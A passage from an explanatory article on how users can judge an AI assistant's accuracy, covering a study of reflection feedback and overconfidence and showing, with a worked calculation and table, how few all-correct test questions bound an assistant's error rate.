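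Other proposals try to change users' habits. Daniela Fernandes of the Aalto team suggests that an assistant should ask people to explain their reasoning, so that they notice what they haven't understood. Her study didn't test this, but *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tried something similar with 704 people. Some got feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking, some got rewards for effort, some got both, and two comparison groups got neither. All five groups predicted their scores on a final test about equally well. They guessed between 0.5 and 0.9 points too low on a scale of six, whereas the Aalto participants guessed too high. Working with AI therefore doesn't always make people overconfident, and a remedy that simply lowers confidence could make some people less accurate about their own performance.

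### How many questions make a test?

The surest way to improve an impression is to check some answers, and people who do this usually check too few. Suppose someone asks an assistant five questions and it gets all five right. If its true error rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁵. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set the chance at 5% and solve for p:

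(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

An assistant that gets 45% of such questions wrong would still pass this test one time in 20. At 95% confidence, five right answers out of five therefore rule out only error rates above 45%. The same sum for longer tests gives:

| Questions, all answered correctly | Highest error rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
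| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 20 questions, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same answer. One mistake in 60 raises the limit from about 5% to about 8%.

An upper limit of 5% on the error rate may be good enough for drafting emails that someone will read before sending, but far too high for doses of medicine. The limit also applies only to questions like the ones in the test. Sixty correct answers about English contract law are little evidence of accuracy on tax, and 60 rewordings of one question are closer to one question than to 60. A lawyer or an accountant could take questions from finished cases, which resemble the real work and have known answers, as long as those answers weren't published where the model could have learned them.

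Users also need to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Aalto participants saw ChatGPT attempt 20 problems, which would have been a reasonable test if they had been told the correct answers. They weren't, so they could only judge it by how many replies looked right.

A saved set of questions is worth rerunning whenever the product changes, as Claude Code did three times in seven weeks. It would catch a serious fault, such as an assistant that starts forgetting its instructions, but not every fault that matters. For example, the word limits that Anthropic withdrew had lowered one test score by 3%. On 60 questions, that would mean about two extra mistakes, which could easily be due to chance.
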